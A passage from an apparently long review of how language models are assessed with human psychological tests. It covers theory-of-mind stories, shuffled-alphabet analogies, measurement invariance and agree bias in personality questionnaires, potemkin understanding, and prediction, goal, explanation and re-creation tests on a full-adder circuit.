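| Strange stories | higher | no clear difference | lower |
| Faux pas | lower | much lower | higher |

The last row is odd because the weakest model came first. In a typical faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The model is asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but usually answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew. That answer is literally true, but the scoring rule counts it as wrong.

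GPT-4 might have been unable to work out what Lisa knew, or it might have worked it out but not said so. To find out which, the experimenters asked it whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't. GPT-4 then got every story right. The experimenters suspect that OpenAI's training against unsupported claims had made the model avoid committing to an answer.

The new question was also flawed, because the right answer was always "more likely that she didn't know", so a model that habitually attributed ignorance would get full marks. The experimenters therefore wrote stories with three alternative endings. In one story, Amanda meets Michael, once an awkward boy who wrote poems, at a school reunion. Depending on the ending, she says that she hopes the awkward poet from her class won't be there, asks where the bar is, or asks whether he still writes poetry. The first remark suggests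 that she doesn't recognise him, the second gives no evidence either way, and the third suggests that she does.

The answers of 900 people changed with the ending, and so did GPT-4's. LLaMA2-70B answered in much the same way whether Amanda asked about the bar or about his poetry. In every version, including the one about the bar, it also answered that somebody had said something offensive. Its high score on the original test therefore probably came from a tendency to give the same answer, which happened to be correct there. LLaMA2-70B scored higher than GPT-4 on the original faux pas test but lower on the follow-ups.

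### Ullman's small changes

Ullman took two of Kosinski's early stories and changed each in four ways that he thought would not make them harder for anyone with theory of mind. When he made Sam's bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn inside, GPT-3.5 still gave a probability of 95 per cent to "chocolate" as what she believed it contained. It also chose "chocolate" when Sam couldn't read (98 per cent), when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label (97 per cent), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87 per cent). The model made similar mistakes in the story about John's cat, predicting, for example, that he would look in the other container even when the cat was in a clear plastic box.

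Kosinski objects that Ullman chose two tasks out of forty and that a few failures don't reveal how often a model fails. He adds that failures can never prove that an ability is absent. Both points are right, but Ullman was more interested in how the model arrived at its right answers than in how often it failed. If the model predicts "chocolate" whether or not Sam can see the popcorn, it is hard to credit the model with working out her belief, even in the stories where "chocolate" is correct.

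Ullman's assumption that the changes wouldn't matter to people is more doubtful. Strachan and colleagues gave similar altered stories to 757 people and to the GPT models. The models did badly, as Ullman had found, but people also failed half of the alterations. Perhaps they stuck to the familiar story, or didn't consider what a glass container implies. An assessor therefore can't treat a model's failure on an altered item as a sign that it lacks theory of mind until she has seen how people do on the same item.

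In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time, with each change testing one explanation of the failure. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors went away when the story stated such things explicitly. So the models may have been able to reason from what Sam knew, but not have known that people can recognise things through clear plastic. The evidence is suggestive, but a story that says Sam recognises the popcorn also leaves the model less to infer.

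### Stories written to defeat models

These results are old. Keller and Eisenmann's July 2026 overview still draws its theory-of-mind scores largely from studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models are far more capable than either. A retest with the same stories would be hard to interpret, because the stories and the debate about them have been public for years.

One solution is to have a program write new stories. One such program, ExploreToM, assembles a plot from a list of possible actions, such as moving an object or telling someone about it. It records what each character has seen and heard, so it can also work out the right answers. It searches for plots that models are likely to get wrong, and it found many that a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 got wrong.

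In *OSCTOM*, Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues (2026) extended the method. Their list of actions includes lying about where an object is, watching through a one-way mirror and double bluffing. They trained the program to choose actions that small classifiers scored as difficult, and had a language model turn each plot into prose. Some questions involve four levels of belief, such as what A thinks B thinks C thinks D believes.

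They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 15,000 of these stories and compared it with other open models on four existing tests. It scored 76 per cent on FANToM, which uses conversations that some characters miss parts of. They contrast this with 0.2 per cent for a model trained on ExploreToM's stories, but that figure comes from an earlier paper and is probably not comparable, since an ordinary Llama model of the same size scored 66 per cent in their own experiment. A gain of about ten points over the ordinary Llama model is more believable.

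Their results also show that a model's score on one test is a poor guide to its score on another. Mistral-NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, scored 90.5 per cent on the BigToM test and 25.6 per cent on the Hi-ToM test. Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 18.5 per cent on BigToM, while the small Llama model scored 86 per cent. With a gap that large, one would want to check whether Gemma had answered in the expected format before concluding anything about its grasp of other minds.

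All of these models are much smaller than the leading models of 2026, so their scores can't be carried over to those models. When a program generates a story with a muddled plot, the muddle may be the reason a model answers wrongly. Srishty and colleagues recommend stricter checks of the hardest stories. Training on the stories also makes them less useful for assessment, since a model that has practised on thousands of belief puzzles may have learned little beyond how such puzzles work.

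### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers had a similar dispute about analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave GPT-3 and university students several kinds of problem. In one, a string of letters changes and the test-taker has to change another string in the same way. If *abcd* becomes *abce*, then *ijkl* should become *ijkm*. Another was a text version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people work out the missing entry in a grid. GPT-3 matched or outperformed the students on most of the problems.

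Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the ordinary alphabet made the letter problems too familiar. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they gave people and three GPT models the same kind of problem with the alphabet reordered or with symbols in place of letters. If the alphabet begins *x, l, v, p*, for example, the string *xlv* should become *xlp*, because *p* comes after *v*. People still did well, but the models did much worse. In later work, Lewis and Mitchell found that the order of the options affected which of two stories GPT models chose as the better analogy.

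Webb and his colleagues replied that the shuffled problems require a test-taker to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models were known to be bad at counting. They reported that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved such problems about as well as people. That supports their explanation, but Lewis and Mitchell had tested models without this tool. A simpler check would be to ask the model separately which letter follows *v* in the new alphabet. Failing the analogy is weak evidence of poor analogical reasoning unless the model can answer this question.

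All of these results come from tests of GPT-3, GPT-4 and models of about the same age, so they are weak evidence of how a model from 2026 would do with a shuffled alphabet.

### Competence and performance

Developmental psychologists have argued for decades about whether failures of this kind reflect a lack of competence or only poor performance. Sceptics pointed out that false-belief tests also require language and self-control, so a child under four might understand Sally's false belief and still fail. Van Duijn and colleagues describe simplified versions that reduce these demands by recording where infants look, and even fifteen-month-olds seemed to pass them. Some psychologists concluded that the ability appears very early and that the demands of the ordinary test hide it. Others thought that simpler processes could explain where the infants looked, in which case infants could pass without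 understanding anyone's beliefs.

An assessor faces the same trade-off with a model. For models that had only been through the first stage of training, van Duijn and colleagues replaced the questions with sentences to complete. They also gave these models the correct prediction before asking them to explain Sally's behaviour, which they acknowledge was an advantage over the children and the chat models. Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, warn that a chat model may refuse a question because of its safety training, and suggest asking, as Strachan and colleagues did, which interpretation is more plausible. They also recommend starting with easier questions about what a character knows, so that an assessor doesn't mistake a failure to follow the story for a failure to understand minds.

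Sometimes a test-taker fails an item because they lack a piece of knowledge. Kosinski mentions a well-known intelligence-test item that poor children got wrong because they didn't know what a regatta was. A language model may similarly fail an item about a transparent bag because it doesn't know that people can see through the bag. An assessor can test for this by asking, in a story with no false beliefs, what a person looking at a clear plastic bag can see.

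A fair test needs both controls against lucky passes, such as true-belief stories, and controls against accidental failures. Hu and colleagues note that a model's size, its later training and worked examples in the prompt all seem to affect scores considerably. Scores obtained with worked examples are hard to interpret, because the examples may explain the format or teach the answer. An assessor can run the test with and without them and report both scores. She can also try examples that show the format but involve no beliefs, as van Duijn and colleagues did in one of their tests with a question about the colour of a jumper.

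Better controls can't remove every difference between a child and a model. Strachan and colleagues point out that the false-belief test is hard for people partly because they know where the object is and have to set that knowledge aside. A language model may have no point of view of its own to set aside. If so, the model doesn't face this difficulty, and the same right answer may reflect a different ability in the model than in a child.

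## Checking whether a score means the same for a model as for a person

Psychologists face a milder version of this problem whenever they give one test to two groups of people. Some items, such as the intelligence-test item about a regatta, are harder for one group even when both groups have the same ability. Psychologists have methods for detecting such items, which an assessor can try on a model.

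### How psychologists calibrate a test

Most of the work on models uses personality questionnaires. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes how psychologists build one. They start from a theory, for example that people differ along five main dimensions (the "Big Five" of open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They write statements that ought to reflect each dimension, and choose a population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. People sampled from that population then rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

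The psychologists look at which answers rise and fall together. If people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves outgoing, both statements may reflect extraversion. The psychologists drop or rewrite the statements that don't fit, then check their choices on answers they set aside earlier. They use the questionnaire to score individuals only after this check.

The simplest equation for one answer is

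*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ.

Here *X*ᵢ is the answer to item *i*, and ξ (xi) is the test-taker's true level of the trait, which nobody can observe directly. The baseline αᵢ is the average answer of people whose ξ is zero. The factor loading λᵢ is how much the answer changes on average when ξ rises by one unit, and it equals Cov(*X*ᵢ, ξ) / Var(ξ). Everything else that affects the answer, such as mood or a misread word, goes into εᵢ.

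Suppose an item has a baseline of 3 and a loading of 0.6, and we measure ξ in standard deviations from the average. People one standard deviation above the average will average 3.6 on the item, and people two below will average 1.8. If the loading were zero, both groups would average 3 and the item would be useless for measuring ξ.

Scoring a test means working backwards through this equation, from the answers to the trait. Since psychologists estimate α and λ from a sample of people, the result is only meaningful for someone to whom the same α and λ apply. Measurement invariance is the condition that they do. Formally, for every level *y* of the trait and every group *g*,

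*F*(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ = *y*),

where *X* is the whole set of answers and *F* is its cumulative distribution. In words, if we compare only people with the same level of the trait, knowing which group they belong to doesn't help us predict their answers. The groups can still differ in how much of the trait they have. The regatta item fails because a poor child and a rich child with the same ξ have different chances of answering it correctly.

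The usual check, confirmatory factor analysis, estimates the baselines (α) and loadings (λ) separately in each group and tests whether they differ by more than chance. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only the loadings to match. If only the loadings match, a higher average score in one group could come from the baselines rather than the trait.

Comparing two groups requires invariance, but invariance doesn't establish construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Sühr and colleagues adopt a definition that requires the trait to exist and differences in the trait to cause differences in the scores. Even showing that a trait exists can take a long time. Psychologists proposed in 1974 that people have a working memory as well as a short-term memory, and spent decades on experiments before they had good evidence that the two were connected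 but distinct. Hardly any of this work exists for language models. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a personality test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

### One item, answered by people and by GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues illustrate such a check with one item, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". It should have a high loading (0.3 or more) on open-mindedness and low loadings on the other traits. The figures for people come from a published sample of 470. For GPT-4, they ran the 60-item questionnaire 100 times at a temperature of one and treated each run as a different person.

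| Trait | Loading in people | Loading in GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Because the researchers standardised the scores, the square of a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for. Open-mindedness accounts for 0.60² = 36 per cent of the variation among people and 0.25² ≈ 6 per cent among GPT-4's runs. The item may mean something different for the model than for people, or open-mindedness may not be a useful way to describe the model. Sühr and colleagues argue that either way, the item can't measure GPT-4's personality.

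This is reasonable, but the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The loading has Var(ξ), the variation of the trait within the sample, in its denominator. If GPT-4 had a perfectly stable personality, the trait wouldn't vary between runs. Any differences between runs would be noise, and an analysis of noise could easily produce a column like the one on the right. GPT-4 gave the same answer in every run to 18 of the 60 items, and the researchers had to leave those items out. So the check shows that a calibration based on differences between people doesn't carry over to differences between runs, but it doesn't show that the model has no stable dispositions.

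One remedy is to make the runs differ on purpose. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answer the questionnaire as imaginary people, based on short descriptions ("I love to hike"). They also set the first answer to different values and let the model continue from there. Among people, the items fall into five clear groups, one for each trait. No model reproduced these groups in any setting. But playing a character isn't the same as having a personality, and different characters might have produced different groups.

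### A human average with no trait behind it

Researchers often report only that a model's average scores are close to people's. This is very weak evidence that the scores mean the same thing, because of how the tests are scored.

About half the items in a good personality questionnaire are reverse-keyed, so that agreeing with them counts against the trait. "I am quiet" might be a reverse-keyed item for extraversion. The scorer subtracts the answer to such an item from 6, which turns a 5 into a 1. Now suppose a model answers 4 ("agree a little") to everything, and the extraversion scale has ten items, five of them reverse-keyed. Its average is

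(5 × 4 + 5 × (6 − 4)) / 10 = (20 + 10) / 10 = 3.0.

In the human reference sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the averages for the five traits run from 2.89 to 3.66. With a score of 3 on each trait, the model would therefore look like an unremarkable person, slightly reserved and moderately agreeable, even though its answers described it as both outgoing and quiet. Any other constant answer gives the same result, because *c* and 6 − *c* always average 3.

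An assessor can easily spot the problem by scoring the ordinary and reverse-keyed items separately. In their 2023 study, Sühr and colleagues subtract the average on the reverse-keyed items (after flipping) from the average on the ordinary ones, and call the difference agree bias. For the model that always answers 4, it is 4 − 2 = 2. Among 1,015,342 people who had taken a 50-item test online, the average bias was close to zero. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 had a bias of about 1.5, far outside the normal human range. GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than that of 89 per cent of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may do better. There is still little reason to omit the check, since it needs no extra data.

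The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that a theory is supported only by tests that put it in "grave danger" of failing. Comparing averages is not such a test of the claim that a model has a human-like personality, because a model with that personality would average about 3, but so would one that always agrees or picks answers at random.

### Whether the score predicts behaviour

A riskier test is whether the score predicts what the model does elsewhere. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this with 17 models and three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and moral values. They counted each model as one individual, which avoided the problem of treating runs as people.

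They first measured reliability, the consistency of the answers under changes that shouldn't matter. Rephrasing the items also makes people change some of their answers, so they tested 150 Americans too. Most of the models were about as consistent as the people. Replacing the colon in "Your answer:" with a question mark usually left at least three-quarters of the answers unchanged. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28 per cent on the racism one.

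A model that answered 4 to everything would pass all these checks perfectly, including the one that reordered the options, because each number kept its meaning. High reliability is therefore no evidence that a trait lies behind the answers, though low reliability is a good reason to stop.

Next, Jung and colleagues compared the questionnaires with each other. People who score high on sexism tend to score high on racism too, and the models showed the same relationship, with a correlation of 0.47. The models also showed two other relationships found in people. However, a correlation across 17 models has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the usual level, and several of these models come from the same families, so they are hardly independent.

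Finally, they gave the models everyday tasks. They asked for reference letters for men and women and counted the gender-stereotyped words. They also asked which neighbourhoods a white or a Black person moving to an American city should live in, and asked for advice on moral dilemmas. If the questionnaires measured anything useful, models with higher sexism scores should have written more sexist letters. But for both sexism and racism, questionnaire scores correlated negatively with bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but praised female candidates for being warm and generous, the kind of language that affects hiring decisions. Within a family, larger models tended to score lower on the racism questionnaire but show more bias in their housing recommendations. For the moral questionnaire, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

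Jung and colleagues suggest that an item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's training against offensive statements, whereas a request for a reference letter doesn't. If so, the score partly reflects how thoroughly the developer trained the model to handle sensitive questions. People also give socially acceptable answers, but their scores on these questionnaires are still somewhat related to their behavior. The study used only one everyday task for each trait, and counting words is a crude measure of sexism, so results from a different task might have agreed better with the questionnaires. Even so, an employer who used the questionnaire to choose a model for writing references might have done worse than one who chose at random.

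### Exams and the mistakes people make

The argument so far is about traits such as extraversion. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) makes a parallel argument about understanding a concept.

Nobody can check every way a student might use the concept of a haiku. Teachers can ask just a few questions because students misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. One student may think the lines have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. Another may think any three-line poem is a haiku. If we ask how many syllables the middle line has, the first student answers eight, the second answers that it doesn't matter, and only someone with the right idea answers seven.

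Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function that takes any relevant piece of text, such as a poem or a definition, and returns 1 if the text is a valid use of the concept and 0 otherwise. One interpretation is correct. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that people can hold and *L* the set that language models can hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions such that anyone with a wrong interpretation in *H* would get at least one wrong. If the two misunderstandings in the haiku example are the only ones people can have, the question about the middle line is a keystone by itself.

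But it is a keystone only for people. A model might answer "seven" and then accept poems with nine syllables in the middle line, an interpretation in *L* that no person holds. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a failure a potemkin, after the fake villages Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. They conclude that human exams are valid for models if *L* = *H*, meaning that models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people.

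This condition is stronger than necessary. A model could misunderstand haikus in an inhuman way and the exam would still work, as long as that misunderstanding led to a wrong answer. The exam only requires that every wrong interpretation in *L* lead to a wrong answer. But exam writers have had centuries to learn how students go wrong and only a few years to learn how models do. A bar exam doesn't need to check whether candidates invent court cases, presumably because hardly any law graduate would. Sühr and colleagues, however, mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had made up.

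### Defining a concept and failing to use it

To find out how common potemkins are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 from literature (such as slant rhyme), nine from game theory (such as Pareto optimality) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They used the definition of each concept as the keystone. Of the models' 224 definitions, 94.2 per cent were right.

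Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly. In classification, it decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. In generation, it produced an instance that met extra conditions, such as a payoff table with no repeated numbers. In editing, it changed an example so that the concept applied or no longer applied. The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong, which the researchers doubled for classification.

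They doubled the classification error rate because a model that guesses between two answers will be wrong half the time. After doubling, guessing gives a rate of 1. The models got 27.5 per cent of the classifications wrong, which gives a doubled rate of 0.55.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers wrong | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5% | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
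| Generation | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled the gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme.

The last step suggests that the model had no single wrong idea of rhyme, so the researchers also tested for consistency. They asked nine models to write true and false instances of every concept, then asked each model, in separate queries, to classify its own instances. The answers from OpenAI's o3-mini were almost always consistent (an incoherence score of 0.03, again doubled), while GPT-4o's often weren't (0.64). On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers were inconsistent slightly more often than random answers would have been.

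A second procedure needs no human graders. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. If the answer is right, the model writes five new questions about the same concept and answers them. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle mistake. The model then grades all the answers without being told which ones it altered. For example, after Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins, it wrote a new one about two people, where one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", then marked that answer wrong.

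Mancoridis and colleagues reason that any such disagreement reveals a misunderstanding, either in the answer or in the grading. They call the result a lower bound because the test misses some misunderstandings, where the model makes the same mistake twice. The average was 0.62, meaning that 31 per cent of the grades were not what they should have been. Calling this a lower bound seems too strong. The grader was told to accept an answer only if all its reasoning was correct, so a slip in arithmetic would count as a failure to understand the concept, as would a "subtle mistake" that turned out not to be a mistake.

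### Whether people would do better

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people can also define things they can't apply, as when students pass exams by memorising definitions. If a correct definition doesn't show understanding even in people, a model that can define a haiku but can't write one may just be like a weak student.

Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this. In a further analysis, they tested a model on ten examples only after it had defined the concept and correctly classified several other examples. This stricter requirement improved the later scores only modestly. They also give examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they picked the examples for that purpose. They had no human comparison group. The LessWrong post says one would have been welcome, but guesses that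 people would fail less often than the models did. That is probably true, but people also did worse than expected on altered stories like Ullman's.

The post also complains that doubling makes the numbers look worse. A reader who sees 0.55 will indeed probably think that the models got more than half the answers wrong. But the researchers doubled only the classification figures, and the post halves all three columns. This gives about 20 per cent for generation and editing, when the models actually got 40 per cent of those answers wrong.

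Some of those errors may have little to do with the concept. Many people who know what Pareto optimality is would also struggle to write a three-by-three payoff table with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. Two of the models failed every generation task in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of those on psychological biases. Haikus and rhymes depend on sound, and a language model works with tokens, so a miscounted syllable isn't clear evidence that the model misunderstands what a haiku is. In the classification task on psychological biases, three psychologists set the correct answers by majority vote, judging whether someone writing on Reddit showed, say, "naive cynicism". Experts may well disagree about that, and the models had their highest classification error rates on these posts, between 31 and 41 per cent.

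The models in the study are also well behind those of 2026, so the rates can't be applied to current systems. But the argument about keystones doesn't depend on the rates. Under that argument, anyone who infers understanding from a human exam has to show that models with a wrong idea of the subject would fail it.

### Ranking models without measuring a trait

Another reply is that benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare models, don't need to measure a trait to be useful. Sühr and colleagues discuss this view, which they take from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. When researchers built new versions of two well-known image-recognition tests, the accuracy of individual models changed a good deal, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. Someone who only wants to know which of two models is better at a kind of task can often rely on such a ranking. Mancoridis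 and colleagues likewise accept that a model that scores 95 per cent on one random sample of exam questions should score about 95 per cent on another.

Sühr and colleagues don't object to ranking, but they think it justifies much less than people claim. The rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data, and people and language models don't learn from the same data. A model that beats people on one task may therefore lose to them on a closely related one. Averages can mislead even in comparisons between models. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on law raises the total far more than extra training on chemistry, but that doesn't mean it raises general intelligence more.

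Showing that a new benchmark agrees with older ones doesn't help much either. The scores might all rise with model size and the amount of training data, and the benchmark was meant to test whether that deserves the name "intelligence". Psychologists instead try to place a construct in a "nomological network", a set of predictions about how it relates to other traits and to behaviour. The predictions that matter most are those that would probably fail if the theory were false.

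### Personality scales and ability tests

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop treating any human test, including intelligence tests and school exams, as a measure of human traits in models. But their evidence, like that of the 2023 study, comes from personality questionnaires, and ability tests may transfer better to models.

A personality item has no right answer, so a model can get an ordinary score by agreeing with everything. On a well-designed ability test, the same habit gives a score no better than chance. A high score on an ability test at least shows that something in the model or its training data produced the right answers. A self-report is useful only if it agrees with behaviour, whereas solving a problem is itself a small piece of behaviour.

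Still, ability tests and personality questionnaires differ only in degree. Ability tests can also mislead. A habit of giving one answer probably explains LLaMA2-70B's high score on the faux pas test, and the potemkin study is also about ability. Personality questionnaires don't always fail, either. Jung and colleagues cite a study by Serapio-García and colleagues that found a personality test reliable and valid for eight of 18 models, although it used random character descriptions to create its sample. The safest course is to check each test separately, and to treat a high score on an unchecked test as evidence only about its items and very similar ones.

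### A psychometrics of machines

Several researchers want a version of psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological traits, for models. Sühr and colleagues list what would have to be settled first. One question is whether a model is an individual or a population. If it is an individual, proper calibration needs a representative sample of models, and it's hard to say what that would be. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals, and the population may change before anyone finishes the calibration.

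Another problem is which traits to measure. Anxiety may be meaningless for a model, and models may differ from one another in ways that have no human counterpart. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a profile that includes calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), suggestibility and the ability to keep track of where information came from. One model might be more accurate than another but easier to talk out of a correct answer, and a single total would hide that. Both authors work for a company, Evolutionairy AI.

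A profile seems more useful than a total, but a disposition with a name isn't necessarily a single trait. Before treating suggestibility as one, a researcher would have to show, as psychologists do for traits in people, that models which give way to a confident user also tend to give way to a false premise or an emotional appeal, and that the score predicts how they behave with real users.

Some of this checking should be easier with models than with people. A psychologist can't give someone the same test twice without the first attempt affecting the second, but a model can start afresh every time. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers can also train several models on the same practice material before a test, so that differences in their earlier training affect their scores less. Researchers can also alter a model's parameters and see whether its score changes as a theory of the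 trait predicts. A change that matched the prediction would be direct evidence for the second condition of validity.

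## Designing tests around what an understander should be able to do

An assessor can avoid some problems with human tests by starting from the thing to be understood. If she wants to know whether a model understands an electronic circuit, she can work out what anyone who understood it should be able to do, and test for that. She then doesn't have to apply a scale made for humans to a model, though she still has to consider how a model could pass without understanding.

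Bieger and Thórisson (2017), in *Evaluating Understanding*, propose a method of this kind. They take understanding something to mean having an accurate internal model of its parts and of how they affect each other and the rest of the world. Someone who knows how a circuit is wired but not what it is for understands it only partly, as does someone who can use it but doesn't know how it is wired. Because this account is model-based, test results can only be evidence of understanding. Bieger and Thórisson look for that evidence in four abilities: predicting how the thing will behave, achieving goals with it, explaining it, and creating or re-creating it.

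### Four tests on one circuit

Their example is a full adder, a circuit that adds three binary digits, A, B and C. Its two output digits give the total in binary, from 00 (zero) to 11 (three). The circuit is made of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and an XOR gate if the two differ. A NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Bieger and Thórisson also include delays, so that signals take time to travel.

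Prediction can run forwards, from inputs to output, or backwards, from output to inputs. If A and C are 1 and B is 0, the total is two, so the output should settle at binary 10. An output of 11 means that all three inputs were 1, but an output of 01 means that exactly one was, so the right answer is a list of three possibilities. Because of the delays, a question also has to specify times. Bieger and Thórisson recommend many small questions about different parts of the circuit, because a wrong answer about the whole wouldn't reveal which part the system had misunderstood.

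A system that passes a prediction test can't just be guessing, and if the test covers enough combinations of values and times, it can't be looking up the answers in a table either. But it may know only which events go together. For this reason, Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues call prediction the crudest form of evidence in *About Understanding*. Someone can use a falling barometer to predict a storm without knowing that pushing the needle back up won't stop the rain. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models that predicted planetary orbits accurately, but the force laws implied by their predictions did not carry over to new problems as Newton's law does. The performance of the system trained on taxi routes collapsed when researchers introduced valid but unusual detours.

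In the goal test, the system must make the adder's right-hand output digit, X, equal 1 within ten seconds without ever turning on the AND gate that outputs 1 when A and B are both 1. One XOR gate compares A with B, and a second compares the result with C to produce X. Everything starts at 0, and the system can set A and B but only watch C.

Bieger and Thórisson leave the delays as symbols. Suppose that signals from A and B take one second to get through the first XOR gate, C's signal takes two seconds to reach the second, and the second gate's output takes three seconds to reach X. A system that understands the circuit can work backwards. For X to be 1 at second 9, the inputs to the second XOR gate must differ at second 6. One of those inputs is C's value at second 4. If C was 0, the first XOR gate has to supply a 1, so the system should set exactly one of A and B to 1 at second 5. If C was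 1, the first XOR gate has to supply a 0. Setting both A and B to 1 would do this but also turn on the forbidden AND gate, so the system should leave both at 0. If C's signal took only half a second, the system would have to set A and B before it could see the value of C that mattered, and an opponent controlling C could always defeat it.

Here the system has to know what its own actions will change, not just which values tend to occur together. It could still succeed through what Thórisson and colleagues call "hacks" and "back doors", such as trying settings until one works. It could also understand the circuit and fail because it can't operate the controls. Thórisson's group therefore prefers to have the system produce a plan, which someone can carry out.

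Explanation requires picking out the cause that matters. Suppose input A of an AND gate is already 1, and the output switches from 0 to 1 when input B becomes 1. The gate needs both inputs, but a proper explanation of the change names B. The gate's rule treats A and B alike, so a system that has memorised only the rule has no basis for choosing between them. Printing out everything the system has stored about the circuit would not be enough either. Bieger and Thórisson suggest checking for memorised explanations by asking for more detail or by changing the situation, for example by asking someone who can explain tennis how to play it in microgravity.

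To test re-creation, they give the system one AND gate and three NOT gates and ask it to build an OR gate. The solution is to put a NOT gate on each input of the AND gate and the third on its output.

| A | B | NOT A | NOT B | (NOT A) AND (NOT B) | NOT of that | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

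The last two columns match, so the new circuit is an OR gate. A system that knew OR gates only from one wiring diagram couldn't have built it. The builder has to know which features make something an OR gate and which are incidental to a particular design. Thórisson and colleagues think the ability to build something may be the strongest evidence of understanding it, and they cite a note the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard, saying that he didn't understand what he couldn't create.

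### Whether passing all four is enough

Bieger and Thórisson accept that a system without understanding might pass some of these tests, but they think it unlikely to pass all four. They say little to support this, though the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Knowing correlations helps a system predict but doesn't help it build an OR gate, and achieving a goal by luck doesn't give it an explanation. An accurate model of the circuit helps with all four tests. Without one, a system would need a separate trick for each test, which seems less likely.

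This argument was stronger in 2017, when, as they noted, virtually no AI system could explain its decisions. Language models now learn from text in which people who understand adders predict their outputs, explain how they work and design new ones. The OR gate above is a standard textbook exercise. One body of text supplies all the tricks, so they are no longer independent. Passing all four tests on a familiar circuit is therefore fairly weak evidence that a language model understands it.

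The argument regains much of its strength if the circuit is new. An assessor could have a program connect gates at random, including an invented gate whose rule she states in the prompt. The program could then derive all four kinds of question from the wiring. She could also check whether the answers are consistent with each other. If the model names B as the cause of a change, it should also predict that the change wouldn't have happened without B.

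As with human tests, a failure may have nothing to do with understanding. Thórisson and Kremelberg also make this point in *Do Machines Understand?* A system might, for instance, have an accurate model of the adder but be bad at reasoning backwards.

### Tasks with changed rules

Changing the rules of a familiar task is often easier than inventing a new one. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this for 11 tasks. Their best-known example is addition in base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10. To add 27 and 35, we first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 63, whereas in base 10 it would be 62. The method is the same in both bases, so a model with a general method of adding should do about equally well in either.

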